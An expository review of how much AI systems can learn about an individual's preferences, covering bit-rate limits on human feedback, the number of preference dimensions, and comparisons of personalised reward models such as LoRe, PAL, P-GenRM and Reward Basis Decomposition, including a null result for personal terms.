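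A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, however well the question is chosen. Questions also can't reveal a preference about something that never differs between the options. Repeating a question averages out random errors but not consistent ones. And if the person has no preference until someone asks, a clever question may create the preference it seems to measure.

Other kinds of answer can provide more information than a choice between two options. Ranking four options has 24 possible results, so it can provide up to 4.6 bits. A sentence such as "I'd rather walk than sit anywhere" can replace dozens of comparisons, but only for a system that can already work out roughly what people mean by it.

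### How much a person's behaviour can reveal

Zheng and Meister also estimate how much information people produce when they act. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in its arrangement, one of about 2⁶⁵ possibilities, in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. Memory champions learn strings of binary digits at 5 bits a second and the order of a pack of cards at 18 bits a second.

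The figure of 10 bits a second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. The highest rates in Zheng and Meister's table are 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The table also gives 39 for speech in 17 languages, three times their figure for listening to English. The speech and listening figures probably differ because researchers estimated the predictability of language in different ways.

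*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only what changes the outcome of a task, so it includes which key someone presses but not how hard. Someone copying a manuscript produces 10 bits a second about the manuscript but almost none about their own values. A pause before Ana agrees to the concert may show that she has doubts, but the rate would exclude it as noise, so the rate is not a strict limit on what an observer could learn from watching her.

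The rate of 10 bits a second still gives a rough upper limit on how much a system can learn from deliberate behaviour. At that rate for 16 hours a day, a person produces about 210 million bits a year, or 26 megabytes, and most of this concerns the tasks rather than the person. A system with no prior knowledge of people would have to learn everything about Ana's values from a fraction of that.

This limit hardly matters for a system that already knows what people are like. At 10 bits a second, Ana could convey the 30 bits for her ten weights in three seconds. If she needs half a minute to read and compare two chatbot answers, and her choice provides 0.19 bits, she conveys 0.006 bits a second, more than a thousand times less. The form of the question therefore limits learning far more than the speed at which people can express themselves does.

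### Why the number of dimensions matters

The calculation with ten weights assumed that people differ along ten dimensions. Suppose they differ along k independent dimensions, each of which accounts for an equal share of the personal variance t. Each weight then has a variance of only t/k, and if the questions vary all the dimensions at once, the weight on Ana's own data becomes

n / (n + k × s/t)

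The number of answers needed to reach a given weight grows in proportion to k, the number of dimensions. With s/t at 4, a weight of 50 per cent takes 40 answers for 10 dimensions and 4,000 for 1,000. In the sample that Eldagla and colleagues used, the median was 225 comparisons per person. At the same s/t, that would give a weight of 85 per cent with 10 dimensions, but only 36 per cent with 100.

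Some dimensions may matter more than others. Suppose people differ along 100 dimensions, and one of them accounts for half of the personal variance. After 100 answers, an assistant could explain 52 per cent of that variance, mostly from the one large dimension. If all the dimensions mattered equally, it could explain 20 per cent. The speed of learning therefore depends on how many dimensions account for most of the differences between people. Having many small dimensions slows the later part of learning much more than the early part.

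### Twenty-one reasons for a choice

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) reports that 21 categories capture more than 89 per cent of the variation in preferences between individuals. If that were right, a few hundred answers from one person might be enough to learn most of how their preferences differ from other people's.

They started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. They kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single question and didn't end in a tie. For each one, they told GPT-4o which answer the visitor had picked and asked it to suggest why. This produced 4,469 different labels, which GPT-4o then grouped into 230 categories. Twenty-one categories each appeared in at least 1 per cent of the data, and together they contained more than 89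 per cent of the labels.

The 89 per cent is therefore a share of labels. It doesn't measure how much of the variance between people the categories explain, because the method never compares one person's choices with another's. The most common categories were clarity (48 per cent of the choices), thoroughness (39 per cent) and accuracy (29 per cent). Nearly everyone wants a clear and accurate answer, so these categories probably belong mostly to the shared part of preference. They may explain why the better answer won, but not any disagreement about which answer was better.

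In a check with 50 people, each saw 20 of the original choices and picked likely reasons for them from a list. They picked GPT-4o's suggested reason more than 70 per cent of the time and "other reasons" in about 8 per cent of responses. This is decent evidence that people find the categories plausible explanations of others' choices. But the raters were also guessing, since none had made the original choices.

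The categories are also broad. "Clarity" covers 474 labels, including one about visual or spatial imagery, so two people who both want clarity may want different things. The reasons also vary by subject. Humour is rare in questions about computer science but common in questions about the arts, so a person's weight on humour may need a separate estimate for each subject. People could differ on fewer than 21 dimensions if most of the categories are things everyone wants, or on many more if the categories group different preferences together.

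### Ten dimensions against a thousand

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human values are learnable only because evolution compressed motivation into a few channels. The argument rests on a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm watches an expert perform a task and assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features. It performs nearly as well as the expert if the number of demonstrations is at least

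m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where ε is the loss of reward one tolerates, δ is the probability of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the expert looks. With the post's values of 0.1 for ε and 0.05 for δ, the formula gives these numbers of demonstrations.

| How far ahead the expert looks | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

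The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, and that ten dimensions would cut that number by a factor of about 200. The arithmetic is right, since the ratio is 177. But the formula shows how many demonstrations are enough, not that fewer would fail.

The choice of ε also inflates the estimates. The post describes 0.1 as a tolerance of 10 per cent, but ε in the formula is an amount of total reward, which can reach 100 over about 100 steps at up to 1 unit each. An ε of 0.1 is therefore a tolerance of only 0.1 per cent. For a tolerance of 10 per cent, ε should be 10, and the formula then gives about 2 million demonstrations for 1,000 features and 12,000 for ten.

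Only the comparison between the two columns still holds. Like the weighting formula, it implies that the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to k. But it doesn't quite measure how fast a system learns values. Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, although it performs nearly as well as the expert. Also, k counts every feature the expert cares about, including shared ones. A system that already knows the shared part only has to learn where Ana stands on the dimensions on which people differ.

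The post suggests testing whether values have about ten dimensions by checking whether gains in prediction accuracy slow down after about 150 pairwise comparisons. Even if values do have ten dimensions, the slowdown will probably be gradual. With ten equal dimensions and s/t at 4, the weight on a person's own data is already 50 per cent after 40 answers and rises smoothly to 79 per cent after 150. Researchers may still be able to estimate k by fitting a curve to measured accuracy, if they know the noise.

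One commenter raised a different objection, in reply to another who had argued that values must be low-dimensional because researchers can make a language model broadly malicious or benign by changing one or a few directions in its internal activity. The objector said that a model probably also has only a few directions for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending a single 16-bit number. The number is useful only to a model that already knows what an elephant is.

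This objection limits what we can conclude from a small k. If people differed only in how formal they want their answers, Ana's preference would be a single number, and a few dozen choices might be enough to determine it. But the system would still have to recognise formality in any sentence on any subject, which takes a great deal of knowledge about language and people. In reply, a commenter in the same discussion accepted that each dimension may take a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one. Another commenter doubted the argument from evolution, because a brain with simple innate rewards can still learn complicated values from a complicated life, as happened with the child who came to love the violin.

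### Learning the dimensions from other people

A system can learn the dimensions from many people and then only has to find Ana's position on them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) build such a reward model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. A neural network turns each answer into d numbers, the reward features. A person's reward for the answer is the sum of these features, each multiplied by that person's weight for that feature. The network learns the features from all the raters together. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only the d weights. This is a simple statistical problem, and the fitting can't get stuck on a false solution.

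Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's average error in the training data can be from its average error across the whole population. Suppose m raters each judge n pairs. Let W be how much the error varies between one rater's judgements, and B how much the average error varies between raters. Apart from smaller terms, the limit is proportional to

√((W/n + B) / m)

Adding raters reduces both terms, but adding judgements from the same raters reduces only the first, so some uncertainty remains however many they make. If W is four times B and a developer can afford 1,000 judgements, the limit is 4.6 times as large when ten raters make 100 judgements each as when 1,000 raters make one each.

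A dataset for learning personal preferences needs many raters and a good number of judgements from each. With only one judgement per rater, a developer couldn't estimate anybody's weights or tell taste from noise. The formula doesn't imply that developers should collect one judgement per person, because it concerns how well the training data represent the population.

In experiments with artificial raters, the model predicted about 70 per cent of a new user's choices after ten examples and adapted well after 30. It also mattered that the data used to learn the features identified which rater had made each choice. An ordinary reward model, trained without that information, did no better when the researchers refitted only its last layer to each user than when they left it unchanged.

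The figure of 30 examples comes from a favourable case. Each artificial rater either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or the number of adverbs, so 13 bits describe a rater completely. The raters never made mistakes. If a quarter of their judgments had been wrong, any method would have needed at least 69 judgments to collect 13 bits. Real people also have likes and dislikes of different strengths, which take more bits to describe.

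The variety of people a system learns from limits how good its shared features can be. The exact condition, given in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026), is that the users' weights must cover every direction of reward that could change which answer is best for somebody. Suppose every user cares exactly twice as much about novelty as about quiet. Their choices then depend only on one combined score, and no amount of data from them would show how much of the score comes from each. The system would badly serve a newcomer who wants quiet but not novelty, even if it had learned from a million others.

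Kang measures learning by regret, the total reward users lose when the system doesn't give them the best answer. If the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, even if it always offers what currently seems best. If the condition fails, regret keeps growing at least logarithmically for every learner in a broad class, so each doubling of the number of interactions can add about the same amount of regret. The proof assumes a fixed set of users and, for each user, a best answer that beats all others by some minimum margin, but real answers are often nearly tied. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the fixed limit, so a developer can't use it to work out whether Ana will have to answer 30 questions or 3,000.

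Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many times each person must compare the same two options in order to rank language models by average utility across a population. One comparison per person can give the wrong ranking, however many people take part. Suppose Ben and Chen each like the film more than the concert by 2 units, while Ana likes the concert more by 5. On average, the concert is ahead by a third of a unit. But under the Bradley–Terry model, Ben and Chen will each choose the concert 12 per cent of the time and Ana 99 per cent, an average of 41 per cent, so a researcher who asks many people like these three once each will conclude that the film is better.

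Asking each person several times reveals how strongly they prefer one option. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to detect. A simpler method, which estimates each person's utilities and averages them, needs repetitions that grow at least as fast as 1/Δ². When Δ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the best methods need about twice as many repetitions, while the simpler one needs at least about a hundred times as many. Existing data contain few repetitions of any kind. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

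Aiyer and Shao allow a person's preferences on different tasks to be unrelated, so a system can't use what it has learned about what Ana wants from a travel guide to predict what she wants from a cookery book. Barreto and Kang assume that one set of weights describes her preferences on every task. This makes learning much faster, but if Ana wants jokes in a travel guide and none in a cookery book, a single weight on humour will be wrong for both.

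## Reward models that separate the shared part from the personal part

The reward model by Barreto and colleagues learns features of answers from many people's data, then fits only a few weights to each new user. Since 2024, several other teams have built models on this principle or looser versions of it and tested them on ratings of chatbot answers, summaries and screen designs.

Such a model can become more accurate without learning anyone's personal preferences. Teams usually start from a general reward model that someone else has trained. Retraining it on a new set of ratings tends to raise its accuracy even when it treats all raters alike, because it adjusts to the kinds of questions and answers in that set. The useful comparison is therefore with a shared model retrained on everyone's ratings but given no information about who gave them.

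### Shared rewards with personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use one of the simplest designs. A fixed, pretrained reward model turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers. LoRe learns how to convert these into a small set of scores, called basis rewards, and gives each user a weight for each score. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. A user's reward for an answer is

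reward = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_B R_B

where B is the number of basis rewards. Suppose there are two, one for detail and one for warmth. A detailed answer scores 3 and 0, and a warm one scores 1 and 2. If Ana's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, her reward is 0.6 for the detailed answer and 1.8 for the warm one, so under the Bradley–Terry model she picks the warm one 77 per cent of the time. If Chen's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, he picks the detailed one just as often.

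LoRe learns the basis rewards and each training user's weights together. For a new user, it fits only the weights. The table gives held-out accuracy for new users, in per cent.

| Dataset | Examples per new user | General model | Shared model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial users, most diverse setting | 9 | 76.1 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | 3.9 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 71.0 |

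Each artificial user is a random mixture of ten existing reward models, so a weighted sum describes these users exactly. The other two datasets contain the choices of real people. Oddly, LoRe gained ten points on PRISM from about four examples per person, but only two points on the summaries from 50 examples per person. If people's preferences between two answers vary along a single dimension, with a standard deviation of 1 unit of reward, four examples should raise accuracy from 61 to about 66 per cent, and perfect knowledge of each person would raise it only to about 70.

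Eldagla and colleagues later found an error in the code that Bose and colleagues had released. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the reward model's input had brackets, quotation marks and commas around every rejected answer. The model could identify the rejected answer from the punctuation alone. When Eldagla and colleagues gave both answers the same format, accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59, the level of the general model. According to their private correspondence with LoRe's developers, the error had affected the published results. The published figure for PRISM was 71 per cent, not 98, so it is unclear how much the punctuation contributed to it.

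PReF, which Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published in 2025, also models each person's reward as a sum of shared rewards with personal weights. It needs about ten answers from a new user to estimate those weights. In a later comparison, it did much better for users in its training data than for new users. On the most diverse artificial users, it predicted 94 per cent of the choices of users it had trained on but only 81 per cent of new users' choices. A single model shared by all users predicted about 90 per cent for both groups.

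*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents preferences as distances. A neural network places each answer at a point in a space where similar answers are close together. Each user has an ideal point in this space, and the closer an answer is to that point, the more the user likes it. The model can therefore easily represent a preference for a medium amount of something, such as answers of moderate length. It learns the network and a few prototype points from all users. For a new user, it learns only the weights for averaging the prototypes into that person's ideal point. In another version, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so the same weights can describe someone who wants jokes in a travel guide but not in a cookbook.

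Chen and colleagues tested PAL on comparisons of Reddit summaries in which a rule had replaced the raters' own choices. A majority of these artificial raters always preferred the longer summary, and a minority always preferred the shorter one. With ten examples from each new rater, PAL predicted 92 per cent of choices, compared with 55 per cent for a non-personal model. A single comparison is enough to tell which group such a rater belongs to. The experiment shows that PAL can find a simple division when there is one, but not that real raters differ in this way.

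### A hidden variable inferred from choices

Variational preference learning, which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents each user by a hidden variable, a list of numbers that can't be observed directly. One network, the encoder, estimates this variable from the user's past choices. A second network uses the estimate to calculate the reward for an answer. Both networks train on choices from all users. The encoder can then estimate a new user's variable from a few choices, without further training.

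This design can represent more complicated differences than a weighted sum can. But if each person provides only a few choices, the encoder may learn to give nearly the same estimate for everybody. The personalised model then works like a shared one, and this failure is easy to miss. Bose and colleagues found that the estimates in variational preference learning hardly changed as users supplied more examples, and accuracy barely improved.

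*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* describes a successor from 2026 that combines the encoder with shared basis rewards. The encoder turns each of a user's choices into a location in a space of preferences and a variance that expresses how uncertain the location is. The system then averages the locations, weighting each by its precision. Suppose one choice places Ana at 1 on some axis with a variance of 1, and another places her at 4 with a variance of 2. The combined estimate is

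(1 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 2

with a variance of 1/1.5, or 0.67. The system compares this estimate with a set of locations that it has learned from everyone, one for each basis reward, and gives more weight to the rewards whose locations are closest to Ana's. During training, it also learns less from a comparison if the basis rewards that matter to the user disagree about it.

One weakness of this averaging is that contradictory choices don't by themselves make the estimate less certain. If both choices had placed Ana at 2, the variance would still be 0.67. The variance can reflect the inconsistency only if the encoder already gives some of her choices a high variance.

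The paper reruns the earlier methods on a smaller language model than the one Bose and colleagues used. The table compares the two sets of results for new users in PRISM, as held-out accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Bose and colleagues, 2025 | Rerun, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 57.3 | 54.9 |
| Shared model | 61.0 | 60.2 |
| Variational preference learning | 58.2 | 58.8 |
| PAL | 59.0 | 60.8 |
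| LoRe | 71.0 | 59.7 |
| Variational reward factorization | – | 61.6 |

Apart from LoRe, the methods that appear in both columns score within about two and a half points of each other. In the rerun, LoRe no longer beats the shared model, which supports the finding of Eldagla and colleagues. The new method scores highest, but only 1.4 points above the shared model, and each score varied by 0.5 to 1 point between runs.

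Even this gain may not come from knowledge about individuals. The new method beat PAL by the most, 1.9 points, when each new user had supplied only one choice, which reveals very little about that user. When the researchers replaced their training objective with the ordinary Bradley–Terry one, overall accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8 to 58.2 per cent, below the shared model. The new objective may therefore have helped mainly by improving what the system learned from everybody. Giving all users the same weights would have shown whether it did, but none of the paper's five ablation tests, which each remove or replace one part of the method, does this.

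The method did make the model's confidence more accurate. On PRISM, its predicted probabilities differed from how often people made those choices by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model. An assistant can use more accurate probabilities to decide when to ask Ana instead of guessing.

### A language model that reads past choices

In *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads three of a user's past choices and the current question, then writes a short description of the user and a scoring scheme instead of using a fixed list of weights. The scheme might give 30 points for helpfulness and 20 for accuracy, and the model uses it to score the candidate answers. One user's scheme changed with the subject. For a request about music, it gave the most weight to specific suggestions, and for a question about moral responsibility, it added points for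 openness to several views.

The language model learns to write such schemes from many people's data. It first learns to imitate examples written by OpenAI's o3 model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for predicting the user's choice and for writing a scheme that covers preferences the user has stated or that another model has inferred. Finally, it trains on an increasing share of difficult cases. The model does not change for a new user, because all the personal information is in the three choices it reads.

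Zhang and colleagues also trained separate versions that read between one and four past choices and tested them on data from Chatbot Arena.

| Past choices the model reads | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

A shared reward model, which uses no personal information, scored 67.2 per cent on the same data, higher than the personalised model did with one or two examples. With three examples, the personalised model was 5.5 points ahead, with a standard error of about 2 points on each figure. On PRISM, the personalised model scored 65.3 per cent and the shared model 63.3 per cent.

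A system may be able to learn more about a person than three choices reveal, even though the table shows no gain from a fourth. In theory, when a system combines one person's data with a prior, its performance should rise smoothly, with each new choice adding slightly less than the last. The table instead shows a jump of eight points and then no gain. Each row comes from a separately trained model, so the jump may partly reflect how well each training run went. The fourth choice may also have contained information that the model failed to use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that three choices are the fewest that can show a consistent pattern, but that doesn't explain why a fourth adds nothing.

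A test in which the model scored answers only by the preferences of eight similar users gives better evidence that a person's history matters. Accuracy fell to 66.9 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 57.7 per cent on PRISM, six to eight points lower than with the person's own choices. This gap overstates how much those choices add to the shared part, because another person's history can make the model's predictions worse. On PRISM, using similar users' preferences was 5.6 points less accurate than using the shared model.

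The best results, 75.9 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 68.1 on PRISM, came from having the model write 16 scoring schemes for each user, averaging the schemes' scores and adding scores from eight similar users. Averaging 32 schemes without using anyone else's preferences did almost as well, so much of the gain probably comes from smoothing out randomness in what the model writes rather than from knowing more about the person.

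In a preliminary experiment on part of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues gave o3 different kinds of information about each person. Without any, it predicted 62.4 per cent of choices correctly. Basic demographic information, such as age, religion and location, raised this to 63.3 per cent, a description inferred from past choices to 64.0, and the person's own statement of how an AI system should behave to 64.2. Combining the inferred description, the statement and the person's ratings of what mattered to them gave 66.2 per cent. Demographic information improved accuracy about half as much as the person's statement did, which suggests that the group part of preference is small for these choices.

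The data may favour personalisation. Zhang and colleagues used subsets of Chatbot Arena and PRISM that an earlier team had filtered for difficult choices by users whose preferences seemed suitable for personalising. This filtering is reasonable for comparing methods, but it makes the personal part look larger than it would for a typical user. Even so, two personalised methods, PAL and variational preference learning, scored 57 to 58 per cent on this data, below the shared model on both datasets.

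### Tests with new people

Held-out accuracy measures how well a model predicts choices between existing answers. A stricter test is whether people prefer the answers a personalised system generates for them. Shenfeld and colleagues report that participants preferred PReF's personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers in 67 per cent of comparisons. Some of those wins may come from improvements that everyone would like, so this figure is an upper limit on the value of the personal part.

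*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) tested a method for choosing the design of app screens that a language model generates. Twenty people judged the same 600 pairs of screens. On average, two participants agreed on 62 per cent of the pairs, where chance would give about 50. Participants' choices matched the majority 67 per cent of the time when they called one screen "better" and 78 per cent when they called it "much better", or about 70 per cent overall. A model without information about who is judging could hardly exceed that 70 per cent on these pairs.

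Some of the remaining 30 per cent must be noise, but there is good evidence that much of it is personal. Thirteen of the participants explained their choices on the 106 most divisive pairs. The researchers randomly split the app descriptions used for the screens into halves, and scored how often each person's explanations in each half favoured readability over visual polish. The scores from the two halves had a typical correlation of 0.92. The equivalent correlation was 0.84 for simple against complete screens and 0.53 for light against dark colours. These correlations are between coded explanations, not choices, and someone might always write about readability without always choosing the more readable screen. Still, careless answers would not produce such consistent scores.

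The system treats a newcomer as a weighted mixture of the 20 earlier participants. The newcomer spends two or three minutes comparing eight pairs, and the system selects each pair based on the previous answers. It gives more weight to earlier participants who made similar choices. For new screens, it finds similar pairs in its data and combines the earlier participants' choices using these weights. Eight answers can distinguish at most 256 (2⁸) kinds of user, which may be enough to find the right mixture if newcomers resemble some of the earlier participants.

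In a live test with 12 new users, participants preferred the screens chosen this way to those from every other method, including one based on shared design guidelines and one based on each participant's written preferences. The sample is small, but the result suggests that, at least for visual design, people's choices can contain information they leave out when they describe their tastes. For chatbot answers, however, o3 had learned slightly more from what people said they wanted than from its own description of them.

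How much personalisation helps seems to depend on how much people disagree. In 2025, Yijiang River Dong and colleagues compared eight personalisation methods on three datasets and found that the methods' performance could differ by as much as 36 per cent when users strongly disagreed. They also found that personalisation could make a model up to 20 per cent worse on measures of safety, so a model fitted to one person can lose some of what it had learned from everyone.

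### Removing the personal terms

The cleanest way to measure what the personal part adds is to remove it from a trained model and test the model again. Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition for this purpose. It splits each user's weights into population weights and a personal deviation, and learns both together with the basis rewards. A penalty discourages large deviations, much as a prior would.

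Reward Basis Decomposition also allows negative weights, which LoRe does not. If the only basis reward is for humour, LoRe must give everyone a weight of 1, so it can't represent a user who dislikes jokes. Reward Basis Decomposition can give that user a negative weight. In a test with artificial users who had opposite tastes, it reached 89 per cent accuracy with one basis reward. LoRe performed at chance with one and needed a second, pointing in the opposite direction, to match that accuracy.

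On Community Alignment, the general model predicted 64.0 per cent of held-out choices correctly. Reward Basis Decomposition did 3 points better. LoRe, with the formatting error corrected, predicted only 61 per cent, although it had fitted 99.5 per cent of its training choices. This gap means it had largely memorised noise.

When Eldagla and colleagues set all the deviations to zero, accuracy hardly changed. The personal terms had lowered it by 0.0007 (± 0.0019), less than a tenth of a percentage point. The whole gain over the general model came from the shared part. Removing the penalty on deviations made no difference, so the penalty was not hiding a real effect. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 or 250 comparisons each didn't reveal a personal part either.

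The researchers then fitted the model to 140 people and adapted it to 60 new ones, changing only each newcomer's deviation.

| Choices from each new user | Shared part only | Adapted to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adapting to a person's choices never improved accuracy. It lowered accuracy in four cases, and in two of them the loss was larger than the variation between runs. A system that weighted a person's choices correctly should not lose accuracy on average, however few choices it had, so the method was probably fitting noise when it had only five or ten.

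The evidence from PRISM is less direct. Eldagla and colleagues found that a person's choices agreed about equally well with a model fitted to that person and with one fitted to somebody else. But the median person in PRISM had only 15 held-out comparisons, and if the penalty keeps every deviation small, the fitted models are all nearly the same, so the test can't detect much difference between them. The checks without the penalty and with more data per person used Community Alignment, so the finding there is stronger.

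### What the shared part contained

The shared part contained information that the general model lacked. On single test splits, it predicted 63.3 per cent of choices in PRISM and 70.5 per cent in Community Alignment, compared with 59.0 and 63.6 per cent for the general model. It also worked for people outside the data it was fitted to. When the researchers divided 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves and fitted a model to each, the model from one half predicted 67.0 per cent of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2 per cent for that half's own model.

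But what people shared in one dataset did not carry over to another. The shared part learned from PRISM predicted only 59.8 per cent of choices in Community Alignment, fewer than the general model did. The two datasets had different participants, questions and answers. A shared model may therefore learn what most people want in one kind of conversation rather than what they want in general, and a personalised model may beat the general one only because it has learned these shared preferences.

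Eldagla and colleagues also tried to find out what the shared part rewarded. They had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in one quality, such as confidence, and measured whether the shared part favoured one side. It seemed to favour confidence, helpfulness, fluency, variety and formatting. These labels are uncertain, because the measured direction for "repetition" changed sign when a different language model wrote the example pairs, even though both sets of examples were correct. Length can't explain people's choices, because they picked the longer answer only about half the time.

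### How strong the null result is

A method may find no personal preferences simply because it can't detect them. To check for this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who liked and disliked different combinations of ten qualities, and had them all judge the same answers. In one test, a single shared direction predicted 52 per cent of their choices, while a user's own direction predicted 91 per cent. On average, a user's own direction predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than another user's direction did.

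They also added artificial preferences to the real PRISM data. They divided the users into two groups, assigned the groups opposite tastes, and changed the numbers that represent each answer so that the recorded choices followed those tastes. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, with only 15 comparisons per person. PRISM therefore contains enough data per person for the method to find preferences as strong as these.

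The test could still miss weaker personal preferences. Suppose the personal part of the difference in reward between two answers has a standard deviation of 0.5 units, half the value used in the calculation for LoRe. Predicting this part perfectly would raise accuracy from 67 to about 69 per cent. The median participant in Community Alignment had about 135 comparisons left for training. If people differ along ten dimensions, that is enough data to achieve nearly half of the gain, or about 1 point, and the test would probably have detected it. If people differ equally along 100 dimensions, the gain would be less than 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The result is therefore good evidence against a large personal part that lies along a few dimensions, but only weak evidence against many small differences.

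The planted preferences were also easy to find because, in both tests, the researchers defined them using the numbers that the pretrained reward model calculates for each answer. A reward model trained to predict average preferences may discard details that divide people but cancel out on average. If Ana cares about such a detail, fitting weights to those numbers can't recover her preference, however many choices she makes. Tests with preferences planted in the same numbers can't reveal this problem. A model that reads the text of the answers, as P-GenRM does, may avoid it.

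Eldagla and colleagues state similar limits. Their finding shows what their method can recover from these data with this representation, not that individual preferences are absent. They used two datasets and one pretrained reward model. Even when they tested the method on artificial users with planted preferences, it matched only about half of those users to their own preferences rather than someone else's.

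### A benchmark with large personal differences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its benchmark contains 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question comes with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover, taken from a longer explanation the user had written. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that deliberately avoided them. A reward model has to pick the answer that covers them.

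Human raters scored both kinds of answer highly for general quality, but for meeting the user's wishes they gave the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the second kind 1.4 to 1.5. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two kinds differ almost entirely in how well they suit the individual.

Without any information about the user, reward models picked the right answer between 48.5 and 75.9 per cent of the time. Gemini-3-Flash did best, with 72 to 76 per cent depending on the subject. Models that received a list of the user's wishes were nearly perfect. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to personal preferences that general training can't capture. They think models score above chance without the list because many personal wishes overlap with what people want in general.

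Part of that advantage may come from quality, because an answer that avoids what the user cares about is often worse for anybody. The answers that avoided the user's wishes also scored lower on helpfulness, averaging 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0.

The larger problem is that the benchmark doesn't test whether a user's wishes differ consistently from what other people want. Suppose Ana asks for a good book about Vienna and explains that she is going there with a small child. A system that doesn't see this explanation will often recommend the wrong book. But Ben, travelling with a small child, would want the same book, and Ana might want a different one next year. The missing information is about her situation, not her taste. To show that the wishes are personal, a researcher would need to find several people who ask the same question but prefer different answers, or one person who shows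 the same preference across many questions. The benchmark can't show either because it has only one question per user.

Ma and colleagues tested whether a user's earlier questions help. Adding them directly to the prompt made reward models worse. When another model, which they call a planner, used the history to predict what the user wanted from the current answer, the reward models given these predictions recovered the loss and often did slightly better than with no history. But the planner had trained on thousands of other users' wishes, so it may have learned what people usually want when they ask such questions. Giving the planner another user's history would show how much of the improvement came from the user's own history.

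There is also little evidence so far that a high score on the benchmark leads to better answers. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to select a chatbot's answers or train the chatbot, and compared the resulting rankings of the models with the benchmark's. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, higher than those for two earlier benchmarks. But with only six models, correlations this size easily arise by chance.

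### Why the results differ

Reward Basis Decomposition and Personalized RewardBench can both be right, because they measure different things. Reward Basis Decomposition looks for preferences that stay the same from one conversation to the next. If Ana wants a short answer on Monday because she is in a hurry and a long one on Tuesday because she isn't, her deviations from the shared preference average out to zero under that measure, whereas Personalized RewardBench counts both in full.

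The two studies also differ in how noisy their data are. The people in PRISM and Community Alignment made real choices, some of them careless and some between answers they liked almost equally. In Personalized RewardBench, the user's list of wishes, rather than anyone's choice, determines which answer is right, and the two answers are as far apart as Gemini-3-Flash could make them. A reward model could therefore reach perfect accuracy there, but the limit for real choices is lower, and it is unknown unless people answer the same questions more than once.

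The two studies also made different comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues compared the personalised model with a shared model fitted to the same people. Ma and colleagues mostly tested general models that had not trained on such questions, so better training on everyone's wishes might have closed part of the gap they found.

P-GenRM is harder to reconcile with the null result, because it gained 2 points over a shared model on PRISM, where Reward Basis Decomposition found no benefit. Zhang and colleagues used a filtered set of users, and their model reads the full text of the answers. It also writes out its reasoning, which the shared model doesn't, and this could improve its judgement of answers for any user. A fair test would train the same language model in the same way on unfiltered data and give it the user's own past choices, a random person's or none. If the user's own choices did no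 better than none, P-GenRM's advantage would come from judging answers better in general, not from information about the user.

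## How well a particular person can be predicted

The tests of reward models used people's choices between chatbot answers, from a handful to a few hundred per person. Other researchers have collected far more about each person, such as a two-hour interview or the answers to 500 survey questions, and used it to predict attitudes, personality and behaviour. As with reward models, the only way to measure what a system has learned about the individual is to see how much better it predicts than a program given only data about the whole population, or only the person's age, sex and politics.

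### Simulating a thousand people from interviews

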